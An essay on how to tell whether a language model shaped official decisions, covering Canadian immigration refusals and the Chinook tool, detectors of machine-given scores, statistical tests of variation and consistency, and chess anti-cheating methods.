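Lawyers noticed the stock wording before they knew about Chinook. In The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*, the lawyer Will Tao recalls clients bringing him templated refusals: "It sounded like the decision-maker wasn't even looking at the documents". A later article on Mondaq lists IRCC's "favourite" boilerplate and attributes it to shortcuts, including "AI-generated notes". Tao's description fits a hurried officer using a template at least as well as it fits AI.

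On 24 March 2022, one officer refused work permits to three Iranians who planned to run the same dental-imaging company in Canada. In *Karimi v. Canada*, the Federal Court (2023) found that the three letters were identical and that the officer's notes differed only in each person's role and bank details. The officer doubted that any of them could support their family for a year. By the applicants' figures, Mousa Karimi needed C$48,167 and had about C$80,000, while Allahyar Barari needed C$32,270 and had about C$260,000. The officer objected that the bank statements contained no transaction history. The judge found that the officer had stated no reason to doubt the money, and ordered a different officer to reconsider all three applications.

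The officer's notes on the three applicants look mechanical, but some of the reasons would naturally be the same because the applicants shared a business plan. One passage discusses the company's non-disclosure agreement and misspells "governed" as "goverened". A library of stock sentences probably wouldn't cover that agreement, and a language model would be unlikely to make the spelling mistake. The officer most likely typed the passage once and pasted it into the other two files.

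A different error appears in two unrelated refusals. Majid Haghshenas wanted to start an elevator business, and Fatemah Mehrara wanted to study management. In both cases, the officer's notes contain the fragment "Weighing the factors in this application", with a full stop where a comma belongs, followed by the same sentence. The error is unlikely to have occurred independently in both cases, so the wording almost certainly has a common source, such as a template. ChatGPT cannot be that source, because IRCC refused Haghshenas in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

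The speed of processing also made lawyers suspicious. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports an efficiency gain of 18% to 30% in a sample study of overseas offices in December 2020. *Processing aids* puts the increase in volume at up to 35%, which would take an officer from 20 files a day to 27. IRCC attributes the gain to less time spent waiting for screens, while the lawyers fear that officers read less. Both could be true, and the total number of decisions cannot show how much each contributed.

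### What the Federal Court asks

A refused applicant can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court of Canada decision, the judge asks whether the officer's reasons justify the result in light of the law and the evidence, but does not decide the application again. If the reasons do not justify the result, the court usually sends the file to another officer.

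Haghshenas argued that AI, in the form of Chinook, had made the decision in his case. The Federal Court (2023) rejected this argument in *Haghshenas v. Canada*. Justice Henry Brown found that an officer had made the decision, and held that a reasonable decision stands "whether or not artificial intelligence was used", because ruling otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

Brown nevertheless accepted that AI had assembled the information for the officer. IRCC denies that Chinook uses AI, and complained in its 2024 briefing that several rulings have linked the two. The same briefing cites *Haghshenas* with approval.

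Most of the officer's notes on Haghshenas were specific, despite the stock ending. The officer questioned a forecast of more than C$540,000 in first-year profit with no evidence of clients, and noticed that the business plan included an office but no warehouse. Somebody had evidently read the plan, so Haghshenas would have struggled to win even if the court had looked more closely at the software.

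Kimia Khosravi had left engineering to become a tour guide and wanted a hotel-management diploma so that she could open a resort on family land in Iran. An officer refused her a study permit because the course was at a lower level than her earlier degrees, appeared redundant and cost too much. In *Khosravi v. Canada* (2023), Justice Sébastien Grammond of the Federal Court described these reasons as three boilerplate sentences that often recur in similar decisions. The officer did not explain why hotel-management training would be redundant for someone with her background.

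Grammond thought the officer had picked out a few facts and generated the reasons "by ticking boxes". The reasons did not address Khosravi's study plan, which was enough to set the refusal aside. The officer's notes disclosed the use of Chinook, but Grammond did not know whether it had caused this omission and did not need to decide. He had written in an earlier case, *Safarian v. Canada*, that boilerplate is not objectionable in itself, provided the officer has considered the facts.

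Other applicants have failed because they could not connect Chinook to an error. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, describe *Raja v. Canada*, in which an applicant argued that the tool's speed made the process unfair. The court rejected the argument because Raja had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook something important.

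Mehrara's lawyers made a more ambitious attempt, filing a 1,105-page affidavit, nearly all of it exhibits, in which Tao described Chinook and related tools. They also estimated how little time the officer had for the file and pointed out that the officer's affidavit resembled another officer's in a similar case. Justice Michael Battista considered the time estimate untested and suggested that government lawyers might have supplied the similar wording.

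The lawyers then asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that officers have considered all the evidence. Battista refused, but Mehrara still won because the officer had seen no logic in her plan to study management and had not addressed her explanation. She had explained that she ran a production workshop until the pandemic and wanted the skills to start another.

### What an applicant can prove

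The court's approach is sensible but limited. A refusal that ignores the main evidence is equally unfair whether the officer typed it, selected template text or had a model draft it. Judges can compare the reasons with the file without a software expert. The author's identity also matters less than it did in the Quebec arbitration, where the parties had chosen their arbitrator by name.

Applicants can still prove that the reasons do not fit the evidence, and Battista said this should not be onerous when the evidence is important. This is easier now that they receive more of the reasons. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*, most people refused temporary visas or permits have received the officer's decision note with the refusal letter since July 2025, and most people refused permanent residence have received it since May 2026. IRCC may remove sensitive parts of a note, but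 a court can request the complete reasons.

Proving what the software did is much harder. Karas (2026) observes in *AI and accountability* that applicants must show how technology affected a decision but often cannot get the information they need. IRCC does not keep the material Chinook generates. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence* reports that an earlier case, *Ocran*, left open whether the missing Chinook spreadsheets made the court's record deficient.

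In *Mehrara*, Battista decided that the court needed only the evidence and the reasons, so it could do without this material. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the ruling entitles a person to know "not much at all" about the use of AI. Battista did caution, Karas and Asadi report, that systematically deleting the material may not be best practice, particularly where the tool displayed risk indicators.

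This approach may protect applicants less as IRCC adopts language models. Khosravi won because the stock sentences ignored her hotel. A model with access to her file would probably have mentioned the hotel, the land and the change of career, and then given plausible reasons to refuse. A court could find those reasons reasonable even if no officer had considered them.

### The refusal of Kémy Adé

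Unlike Khosravi's letter, Adé's contained specific details about her work, but they were false. IRCC also volunteered that it used generative AI, apparently for the first time in a refusal, according to the Toronto Star report quoted by Slashdot.

IRCC told Parliament that it used no external generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, to support decisions on applications (openparliament.ca, 2024). In its February 2026 briefing for the minister, IRCC omits the word "external" but announces an internal chatbot with ChatGPT-like abilities, which staff can use for writing, summarising and analysis (*Question Period Note*, 2026). An officer who asked the chatbot to summarise Adé's file might have regarded this as routine office work.

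The first of the two claims in the letter's notice was that an officer had verified all the generated content. Verifying a list of job duties means comparing it with the duties in the application, and nobody who compared Adé's immunology work with a list of control circuits and robot panels could have thought they matched. If a model generated the list, the check failed on the point that decided the case.

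Despite the error, the officer may have done some checking. They may have compared the text with the wrong file, or checked her dates of employment and skimmed the rest. The error is also weak evidence of how often verification fails at IRCC. Adé could spot this mistake at once because it was absurd, but an applicant might miss a summary that shortened a job by two months.

The second claim was that AI had neither made nor recommended the decision. This could be true even if a model supplied the false duties. However, an officer who trusted those duties would have had little choice but to refuse, because refusing someone who built robot panels might have been correct.

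A model may not have invented the duties. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration website, attributes the mismatch to a wrong code from the list Canada uses to classify jobs, which an officer could enter without AI. A wrong code would explain why IRCC compared Adé's duties with those of another occupation, but it would not explain why IRCC attributed that occupation's duties to her, unless somebody also mixed up the two sets of duties.

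Someone with access to the records could narrow down the cause by searching them for the wording. If it matches the official description of another occupation, a wrong occupation code becomes a more likely cause. If it matches another applicant's employment letter, somebody probably mixed up two files, or a model received the wrong one. If it appears nowhere else, the best explanation is that a model invented it.

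IRCC reopened the file, but the March and April 2026 accounts by Peoples Gazette and Powell report no new decision. Reopening it suggests that IRCC took the complaint seriously, but is not an admission that AI caused the error. Even an approval would show only that the first decision was wrong.

In April a senator asked how the government would keep AI hallucinations from harming qualified applicants. Pierre Moreau, the government's representative, did not answer the question and said instead that AI makes no final decisions on immigration (Senate of Canada, *Question Period*, 2026). He first said that AI sorts the files and then denied that it triages people, although IRCC's briefing lists triaging applications among the department's uses of AI.

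### How much a repeated paragraph is worth

Repetition is good evidence that someone used a template. To be evidence that a language model drafted the reasons, it must also be more common in model-drafted letters than in others. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = share of model-drafted letters with the feature ÷ share of other letters with the feature

As with a detector's flag, the ratio multiplies the starting odds.

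Suppose a model drafted the reasons in 1,000 of 10,000 refusals, and officers prepared the other 9,000 by typing, pasting or using Chinook. The office told the model to follow its usual wording, so one stock paragraph appears in 80% of the model's letters and 70% of the officers' letters. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 70, or 1.14. The paragraph appears in 800 of the model's letters and 6,300 of the officers', so the probability that the model drafted a letter containing it is 800 ÷ 7,100, or 11%, compared with 10% for any letter picked at random.

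The table adds three other cases, all with invented rates and the same starting probability of 10%.

| Feature of the letter | Model-drafted letters | Other letters | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a model drafted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock paragraph, model follows house wording | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 11% |
| Stock paragraph, model often rephrases | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | 6% |
| False fact that appears nowhere in the applicant's file | 2% | 0.2% | 10 | 53% |
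| Same false fact in unrelated files from different officers | 0.5% | 0.01% | 50 | 85% |

In the second row, word-for-word repetition makes it less likely that a model wrote the reasons, because templates reproduce sentences exactly more often than models do. Reasons that don't reflect the file at all may also be evidence against a model, if the model had access to the file.

Several stock sentences together are still weak evidence of machine authorship. If each of the three in Khosravi's refusal had a likelihood ratio of 1.14 and they were independent, together they would raise the probability of machine authorship from 10% to 14%. But an officer who inserts one stock sentence is likely to insert others, so the real increase would be smaller.

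False facts are more informative because officers who work from templates make fewer of them. An applicant can check a false job history without any theory about writing style, as with the phantom citation in the refugee decision that Mach reported. But the ratio of 10 in the table depends on how often officers mix up files, and it might be close to 1 in an office with careless filing.

The same false fact in unrelated files is even stronger evidence, provided the auditor can rule out copying. An officer who pastes an earlier refusal into a new file may leave in the previous applicant's job duties, much as the officer in *Karimi* repeated a spelling mistake. The auditor should therefore check whether the letters came from one officer or one template. If officers in several offices describe different scientists as electricians, and the wording differs in each letter, a stock sentence cannot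 be the cause. A faulty occupation code in the database could still be the cause, so the auditor would need to check the codes before blaming a model.

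## Telling human from machine scores when there is no text

Many decisions consist of a score, a rank, or a yes or no. AI-text detectors and stylometry need prose, so a reviewer who takes a score from a language model can avoid both by leaving the comments box almost empty. An auditor can still examine how the scores relate to each other and to the things scored, which, unlike wording, is evidence about who chose the outcome.

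### How J-Detector works

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, call the task "judgment detection". A detector receives a group of items, such as four conference papers, and the scores that one judge gave them, but no comments. It has to determine whether the judge was a person or a language model.

The program J-Detector starts with the scores. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, rates each paper overall and on soundness, presentation and contribution, and also rates their own confidence. People and models tend to fill in these five ratings differently, and the confidence rating is especially useful for telling them apart.

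J-Detector also measures the judged item's length, range of vocabulary, readability, sentence structure and use of hedging words such as "possibly". A small language model then rates the item's style, wording and format, and scores it on the judge's own scales. These features help because language models tend to favour long, polished text more than people do. A person might prefer the longer of two answers once, but a judge who does so in fifteen of sixteen pairs looks more like a model.

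A classifier trained on scores of known origin turns all this into log-odds for each item, which are positive if a machine judge seems more likely. J-Detector adds up the log-odds over the group. If four papers have log-odds of 0.8, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 that a machine scored them. This assumes that machine judges are as common as human ones and that the four papers provide independent evidence.

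### Results on four datasets

Li and colleagues took four datasets of human judgments and had 20 language models judge the same kinds of item. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of machine-scored groups that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives the results for groups of four, multiplying F1 by 100. The ranges cover three types of classifier.

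| Dataset | Judge's task | Scores per judgment | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Rate a chatbot's answer | 5 | 99.5–99.8 | 1.00 |
| NeurIPS | Review a paper | 5 | 97.0–98.7 | 1.00 |
| ANTIQUE | Rank three answers by relevance | 1 per answer | 82.6–85.4 | 0.91–0.93 |
| HelpSteer3 | Say which of two answers is better, and by how much | 1 | 68.1–74.0 | 0.73–0.77 |

The HelpSteer3 result is weaker than it looks. If machines scored half the groups in a test, a detector that flagged every group as machine-scored would get an F1 of 67. J-Detector's AUROC on this dataset is better than chance, but not high enough to justify accusing anyone.

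The reliability of a detector's flags also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of groups scored by machines. If that share were 2%, about a third of the flags would be wrong even with error rates of only 1%.

When each item has five scores, the pattern among them is nearly enough to tell whether a person or a model produced them. An ordinary text classifier that saw only the judgments reached an F1 of 98.1 on HelpSteer2 and 96.2 on NeurIPS, but 50.9 on HelpSteer3 and 30.0 on ANTIQUE. When there is only one score, the detector has to relate it to the item. Li and colleagues also asked a language model whether the scores came from a person or a model, and it did about as well as guessing.

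### What makes machine scores harder to detect

When Li and colleagues gave the detector only one of the five NeurIPS scores, F1 fell from 97.2 to 72.3. On HelpSteer3 they merged the seven possible answers into three (first answer better, about the same, second answer better), and F1 fell from 72.9 to 57.7.

Mixing models hurt detection even more. F1 on HelpSteer2 fell from 99.8 to 66.9 when the judgments came from a pool of up to ten models. A detector that flagged everything would score about the same on an evenly split test. The drop on NeurIPS was much smaller, apparently because the models were more alike in how they reviewed papers.

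*Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026) helps explain why mixtures are difficult. Nine models each scored the same 120 items three times. Each model was consistent across its three runs, but agreement between models was close to chance. A classifier identified which model had produced a set of scores 77.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A detector trained on one model's scores may therefore be little help in detecting another's.

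Li and colleagues found that larger models were harder to detect than smaller ones from the same family, and that models trained for reasoning or judging were harder to detect than standard ones. Models ranked higher on LMArena, where people vote between chatbot answers, also tended to be harder to detect. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, so its best results may not hold for the models an office would use now.

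J-Detector was trained on more than 60,000 labelled examples per dataset. With only 60 examples, as a new conference might have, it scored 64.4 on peer reviews. A text detector scored 67.2, and the two combined scored 74.6, so reviewers' scores can still improve detection when their comments are available.

An auditor of a grants office could take human scores from before 2022 and produce machine scores by running a model on the same applications, but would have to guess which model the office used and what instructions the office gave it. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), five AI reviewers all rated 120 papers higher on average than the human reviewers had. When told to be strict, three of the five rated the papers lower than the humans had. An auditor who expected machine scores to be generous would miss an office that told its model to be strict.

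### Why more decisions help

On HelpSteer3, J-Detector's F1 rose from 63.9 for a single judgment to 85.0 for groups of sixteen. A simplified model shows why a single judgment is hard to classify. If the detector gives each decision a suspicion score, and machine decisions score on average 0.5 standard deviations higher than human ones, the two distributions overlap heavily and AUROC is only 0.64.

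Adding up the scores from n independent decisions multiplies the average difference between human and machine scores by n but the standard deviation only by √n, because high and low scores partly cancel. The difference measured in standard deviations therefore grows by a factor of √n. If it is 0.5 for one decision, it is 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 for sixteen, and AUROC rises to 0.92.

Real decisions are rarely independent. If every pair of suspicion scores from the same source has a correlation of ρ, the separation is:

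separation = 0.5 × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

| Decisions | Separation, independent | AUROC | Separation, ρ = 0.2 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 0.998 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

With a correlation of 0.2, sixteen decisions are worth only four independent ones, and no number of decisions can raise AUROC above 0.79.

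Shared guidelines make different officers' decisions correlate. If managers tell every officer in March to be stricter about bank statements, their refusals shift together, and a detector trained on February's decisions may mistake the shift for a sign of machine authorship. Decisions on related cases are also correlated, so sixteen applications that one agent prepared from the same business plan provide little more evidence than one.

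Guidelines can also reduce the initial difference of 0.5, because an officer and a model applying the same income threshold will usually reach the same result.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most machine decisions when its false positive rate is set low enough to support an accusation. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector with a separation of 2.0 catches only 37% of machine-scored groups.

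### Decisions to grant or refuse

A visa decision has one dimension and two values, which is the least informative kind of score. Li and colleagues propose a formula for how detectability depends on the form of the decision:

detectability = 1 − exp(−β × m × d × ln S × TV²)

Here m is the number of decisions, d is the number of scores in each, S is the number of values a score can take, and TV is the total variation distance between human and machine scores. The constant β depends on the dataset and the model.

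A NeurIPS review contains one score with ten possible values, one with five and three with four. The natural logarithms of these numbers of values add up to 8.1, compared with 0.69 for a visa decision, which has two possible outcomes, grant or refusal. By this formula, an auditor would need about twelve visa decisions to match the evidence in one review.

Twelve is only a rough guide. The formula treats a paper's five scores as independent evidence, although soundness and overall rating usually rise and fall together, so it overstates how much evidence a review provides. It also assumes the same TV for both kinds of decision. Reducing scores to two values often hides a difference completely. For example, an officer who would give an applicant 55 out of 100 and a model that would give 90 would both grant the visa.

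An auditor could compare approval rates instead. If officers grant 60% of a certain kind of application and a model would grant 70%, one approval is almost no evidence, but the number of approvals in 100 independent decisions would distinguish the two with an AUROC of 0.93. This works only if the auditor knows that those officers, deciding without a model, would approve 60% of those applicants.

The rates at which people reach a given decision can differ enormously. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They estimated that two of the magistrates would disagree about 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. If one of them took over the other's cases, the outcomes would change as abruptly as if a machine had taken over.

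### Choosing test cases

Detection becomes much easier when the tester chooses the questions. In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) gave 11 questions from research on cognitive biases to 914 people, 12 language models and a system built to impersonate survey respondents. One question was how many different two-person committees a group of ten can form. A model can easily calculate the answer, 45, but a person in a hurry may guess.

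For each test, Dgani and colleagues left one model's answers out of the training data and then tried to distinguish them from people's. The average AUROC was 0.993, and 0.983 for the impersonator. Three questions worked as well as eleven. The models included GPT-6 Astra, so this kind of test can still work on newer models.

The people in the study were paid volunteers on an online platform, and trained officials might answer more like a model. More importantly, a visa office would not answer a quiz, so an auditor would have to build test applications on which officers and models are likely to differ.

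Posner and Saran (2026) offer one idea for such a case in *Silicon Formalism*. They gave GPT-5 an experiment that other researchers had run on 61 American federal judges. A passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car accident, and the judge had to decide which of two states' laws applied. One state capped these damages at $250,000. The versions of the case differed in which answer was correct and which side was more sympathetic.

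GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31% of their decisions although the law called for it in 46%. An auditor could therefore send an office cases in which a strict rule gives a harsh result, and check whether any of the decisions depart from it.

A strict human official would never bend the rule either. Posner and Saran point out that one of the two legal tests in the experiment arguably gave judges some discretion, so some of the judges' supposed errors may have been legitimate. The signature also depends on the model, since two Llama 4 models avoided the cap much as the judges did.

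### Submitting the same case twice

Many people expect a machine to treat identical cases identically, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so here. Each gave the same answer in all 25 runs of each of the eight versions. The older GPT-4.1 was just as predictable but was right in only half its runs, since it followed the law every time under one legal test and never under the other. The judges were unanimous in two of the eight versions, though only about eight judges saw each.

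Models are less consistent on other tasks. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate papers twice. When asked only for a rating, the two most consistent reviewers changed it in 5% and 6% of cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model comparing answers repeated its own verdict about 86% of the time. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable model on one benchmark gave the same verdict three times running in only 61.3% of cases.

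Models are much less consistent on complex tasks. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a study that ran legal tasks 1,000 times each on four models from 2024 and 2025. The models were 97% to 100% consistent on multiple-choice questions, but 17% to 61% consistent on complex legal analysis. Complex answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the conclusion matched, so the conclusions alone were probably more stable.

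Matching decisions on two identical applications are weak evidence of a machine. Suppose a model gives identical applications the same result 95% of the time, and two randomly chosen officers do so 75% of the time. One match multiplies the odds of machine authorship by 95 ÷ 75, or about 1.3, and ten independent matches multiply them by about 11. A mismatch divides the odds by five. In easy cases, officers nearly always agree too, so a match is almost no evidence of a machine.

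An applicant who reapplies with the same documents cannot run this test properly, because the second officer may see the first refusal and repeat it. A regulator could run it better by having the office decide a sample of old files again without showing officers the earlier results.

### Low variation as a signature

When one model replaces many people, the differences in how those people decide should disappear. For example, forty officers might each decide 200 randomly assigned files, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points in their refusal rates. If a single model then makes all the decisions and refuses 35% of applicants, the standard deviation should fall to about 3.4 points, the variation that random assignment alone would produce.

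Machine scores for scientific papers also vary less than human scores. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared the two for papers submitted to ICLR. The standard deviation was 1.9 for the human reviewers, 1.0 for a GPT model, 0.8 for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. The human figure is higher partly because it combines many reviewers, some harsher than others, while each machine figure comes from one model. The comparison is therefore more relevant to an office that replaces its staff with a model than to a single reviewer suspected of using one.

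Individual machine respondents can also give unusually uniform answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 language models answer a 68-item workplace questionnaire in the roles of real Lithuanian employees. The standard deviation within each respondent's answers averaged 1.19 for humans and 0.79 for machines. A simple classifier could separate every model's answers from the human ones, with a median AUROC of 0.99. Telling the models to correct their biases, or showing them real people's answers, did not close the gap.

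Different models can agree with each other too. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found more agreement among nine models than among human raters on nine of ten questions about hateful comments. Baumann and colleagues report that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. But in Nasser's study the models hardly agreed, so an auditor cannot assume that scores from an office using several models will vary little.

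Human scorers sometimes agree as closely as machines do. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the ratings of nine human annotators had an average correlation of 0.967. Training, a detailed rulebook or a manager who checks everyone's refusal rate could produce similar agreement among visa officers. A sudden drop in variation is more suspicious than low variation alone, especially if no new rules or training were introduced at the same time.

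Officers' decisions may keep much of their variation even when a machine advises them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, describes a study in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. An auditor who found ordinary human variation in such a court could not rule out that a machine was involved.

### Human decisions that look mechanical

Predictability is also an unreliable sign of a machine, because some human magistrates are almost as predictable as a formula. Manchanda and colleagues fitted small decision trees, which are short sets of yes-or-no rules, to the bail decisions of each of 21 Texas magistrates. After they set aside cases that no good tree could explain, the rules matched at least 85% of the decisions for 17 of the magistrates. However, magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that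 always predicted refusal would have matched that many.

The cases that the rules could not explain may be more useful to an auditor. They made up 2% to 33% of each magistrate's decisions. Manchanda and colleagues checked the hearing records for a sample of these cases and found an explanation for each: an error in the data, charges in another county, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned that was missing from the database.

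A scoring program that receives only the database fields cannot respond to details found elsewhere in the file. If an office's decisions always match what those fields predict, even when the files contain unusual facts, then either a program made the decisions or the officers did not use the rest of the file. A language model with access to the whole file could respond to the details as a magistrate does, so finding decisions that depart from the predictions would not rule out a machine.

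## Machine choices detected in chess moves and petrol prices

Chess players who secretly get moves from a computer and petrol stations that let software set their prices produce no text for a detector to examine, so chess officials and economists had to infer machine involvement from the moves and prices alone. Their methods work fairly well under conditions that few public offices meet.

### How often an honest player matches the engine

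A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and picks moves. An engine on an ordinary phone can now beat any human. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, developed the statistical test that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses to detect players who consult an engine.

An accusation from 2006 shows why a test was needed. During the world championship match that year, Veselin Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, claimed that Vladimir Kramnik's moves matched those of the engine Fritz suspiciously often. According to *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, others could not reproduce the comparison because they did not know how long Fritz had spent on each move or in which mode it ran. No one knew how often an honest player of Kramnik's strength would match Fritz's choices, either.

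Regan worked out that human baseline from hundreds of thousands of games. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system*, reports that players rated 1400 choose the engine's top-ranked move about 39% of the time, players rated near 2100 about 50%, and the world's best, at 2800, about 61%. The range is narrow partly because roughly a fifth of positions have a best move that almost everybody finds.

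FIDE tests games in two stages. A quick screening compares each player's errors and how often their moves match a chess engine's with the average for their rating. The result is put on a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, like the number of heads in 100 coin flips. If a result looks unusual, officials can request a full test, which takes hours of computing per game.

The full test estimates how likely an honest player of that rating would be to choose each legal move in each position. It uses only the engine's values for the moves and a few numbers describing the player's skill. If one move is far better than the rest, most players will find it. If several are nearly equal, even a strong player will often choose a different one from the engine. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, give the test's z-score for matches, where r is the probability of a match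 in each position:

z = (actual matches − sum of r) ÷ √(sum of r × (1 − r))

Suppose a player rated 2100 matches the engine on 127 of 200 moves. In the screening, the expected number of matches is about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so the player is 3.8 standard deviations above average. In the full test, 80 of the positions turn out to have an obvious best move, which a player with this rating finds 95% of the time. In the other 120, such a player would match the engine 40% of the time. The expected number of matches is therefore 76 + 48 = 124, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so the player is only 0.5 standard deviations above average.

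Regan says that the full test most often shows that the player faced easier choices than usual. The formula treats moves as independent, which is not quite true. Regan's slides, *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, describe a correction for this and a check of the model on millions of randomised trials.

### Testing 100,000 results a year

If the positions had been ordinary, z would have stayed at about 3.8. An honest player has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of scoring that high. But FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so honest play alone should produce about seven such scores each year.

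FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) therefore set much higher thresholds than most sciences use. The table gives the number of wrong flags to expect if all 100,000 results were honest.

| z-score | Chance for one honest result | Wrong flags per 100,000 | Use in FIDE's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 160 | 620 | Can support other evidence |
| 3.80 | 1 in 14,000 | 7 | Can support other evidence |
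| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 1 | Enough alone in online chess |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 | Enough alone in face-to-face chess |

At a threshold of 5, the chance of at least one wrong flag in the year (the family-wise error rate) is about 3%. A player who exceeds the relevant threshold has to rebut a presumption of cheating, so FIDE has good reason to keep wrong flags rare.

The online threshold is lower because online cheating is more common. Regan puts the rate of cheating at about 1 in 50 online, compared with between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 in person. FIDE estimates odds of about 1,000 to 1 that a player who reaches the online threshold of 4.25 has cheated. At Regan's online rate, 100,000 results would include 2,000 from cheats, and the honest players would produce about one false flag. FIDE's estimate is therefore right if about half of the cheats reach the threshold. If only 1%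 of them did, the odds would be about 20 to 1.

Testing the same player after every round also increases the chance of a false alarm. Turk and Polson propose a running score that starts at 1. After each game, officials multiply the score by a factor that averages no more than 1 for honest play, and they flag the player if the score reaches 100. An honest player has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often officials check. An auditor who checks an agency's decisions every month could use the same kind of score.

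### Hans Niemann and occasional help

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the American Hans Niemann at a tournament in St. Louis and withdrew. Carlsen later resigned an online game against Niemann after playing one move, which many people took as an accusation of cheating. The St. Louis organisers asked Regan to analyse Niemann's recent play. Time reported that Regan found the play within the expected range for Niemann's rating, but was not exonerating him. Regan also largely endorsed a Chess.com report that accused Niemann of cheating online.

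A normal z-score is weak evidence of innocence when a player may have had only occasional help. The Los Angeles Times article *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022) notes that advice on one or two moves at a critical moment can be enough for a top player to win. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) cites earlier research with a similar finding.

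Suppose a grandmaster plays nine games of 30 analysed moves each and would normally match the engine on 60% of them. The grandmaster consults an engine twice a game, in positions where they would have found its move 30% of the time anyway. The 18 consultations add about 12.6 matches to an expected 162. The standard deviation is 8, so the expected z-score is 1.6. This player has about an 18% chance of reaching 2.5. They would have to cheat in the same way for about ten tournaments before the expected z-score for all the games combined reached 5.

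Regan's z-score also does not account for which positions produced the matches. A match on a move that honest players find 10% of the time adds as much to the total as one on a move they find 90% of the time. A cheat could use the engine on the hardest moves and play slightly worse on easy ones, leaving the total unchanged. Turk and Polson suggest checking how a player's accuracy changes as positions become harder or easier during a game.

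In simulated matches of up to 60 games, this test caught 98% of players with blatant help, 46% of those with moderate help and almost none of those with subtle help. It wrongly flagged none of 400 honest players. But the simulation used engine help to improve the move after a difficult position, and a real cheat would presumably want help with the difficult move itself. The detection rates may therefore be a poor guide to real games.

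The same difficulty would arise with an official who usually decides alone but asks a model about the few hardest cases. The official's decisions would look human overall, although the model may have decided the cases that most needed judgement.

### Other evidence in chess cases

FIDE's investigators also consider physical evidence, witnesses' observations and the opinions of strong players. They treat a complaint as manifestly unfounded if its only basis is that somebody played better than their rating. At the 2025 World Cup, officials used thermal scanners and equipment that detects electronic devices, and ran Regan's software on all the games, according to The Bridge.

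Finding a device can matter more than analysing the moves. According to Chessdom, the case against grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko began when officials found a phone at a Spanish team championship in October 2024. It ended in 2025 with a three-year ban and the loss of his grandmaster title. For an agency, the closest equivalent to the phone is a software contract or a log showing that an officer opened the tool.

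A recent dispute concerned statistics that players are much more likely to misread. Kramnik, the target of the 2006 accusation, spent years publicly questioning other players' online results. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) records a complaint from its Fair Play Commission that he relied mainly on winning streaks, accuracy figures and performance ratings. Regan and two other experts the commission consulted considered the accuracy and performance figures unreliable as proof of cheating. One of them, David Smerdon, applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks normal.

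Long winning streaks look more suspicious than they are because people pick them out after the games have been played. A player who wins 90% of games has only a 0.5% chance of winning the next 50. But in 10,000 online games, the same player should have about five separate streaks of at least 50 wins. Anyone who searches the whole record and reports only the best streak makes the same mistake as someone who tests thousands of players and reports only the highest score.

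In July 2026 FIDE's disciplinary body banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, mainly for how he had treated the players he named. It did not rule on whether the method was valid, because Kramnik had not fully disclosed it. World Chess reports that Kramnik rejected the decision, saying FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns".

### Petrol stations that changed how they set prices

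Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for pricing algorithms at German petrol stations by identifying stations whose pricing behaviour changed suddenly. Trade publications reported that AI pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record shows which stations adopted it. The economists also had no equivalent of a chess engine to compare prices with.

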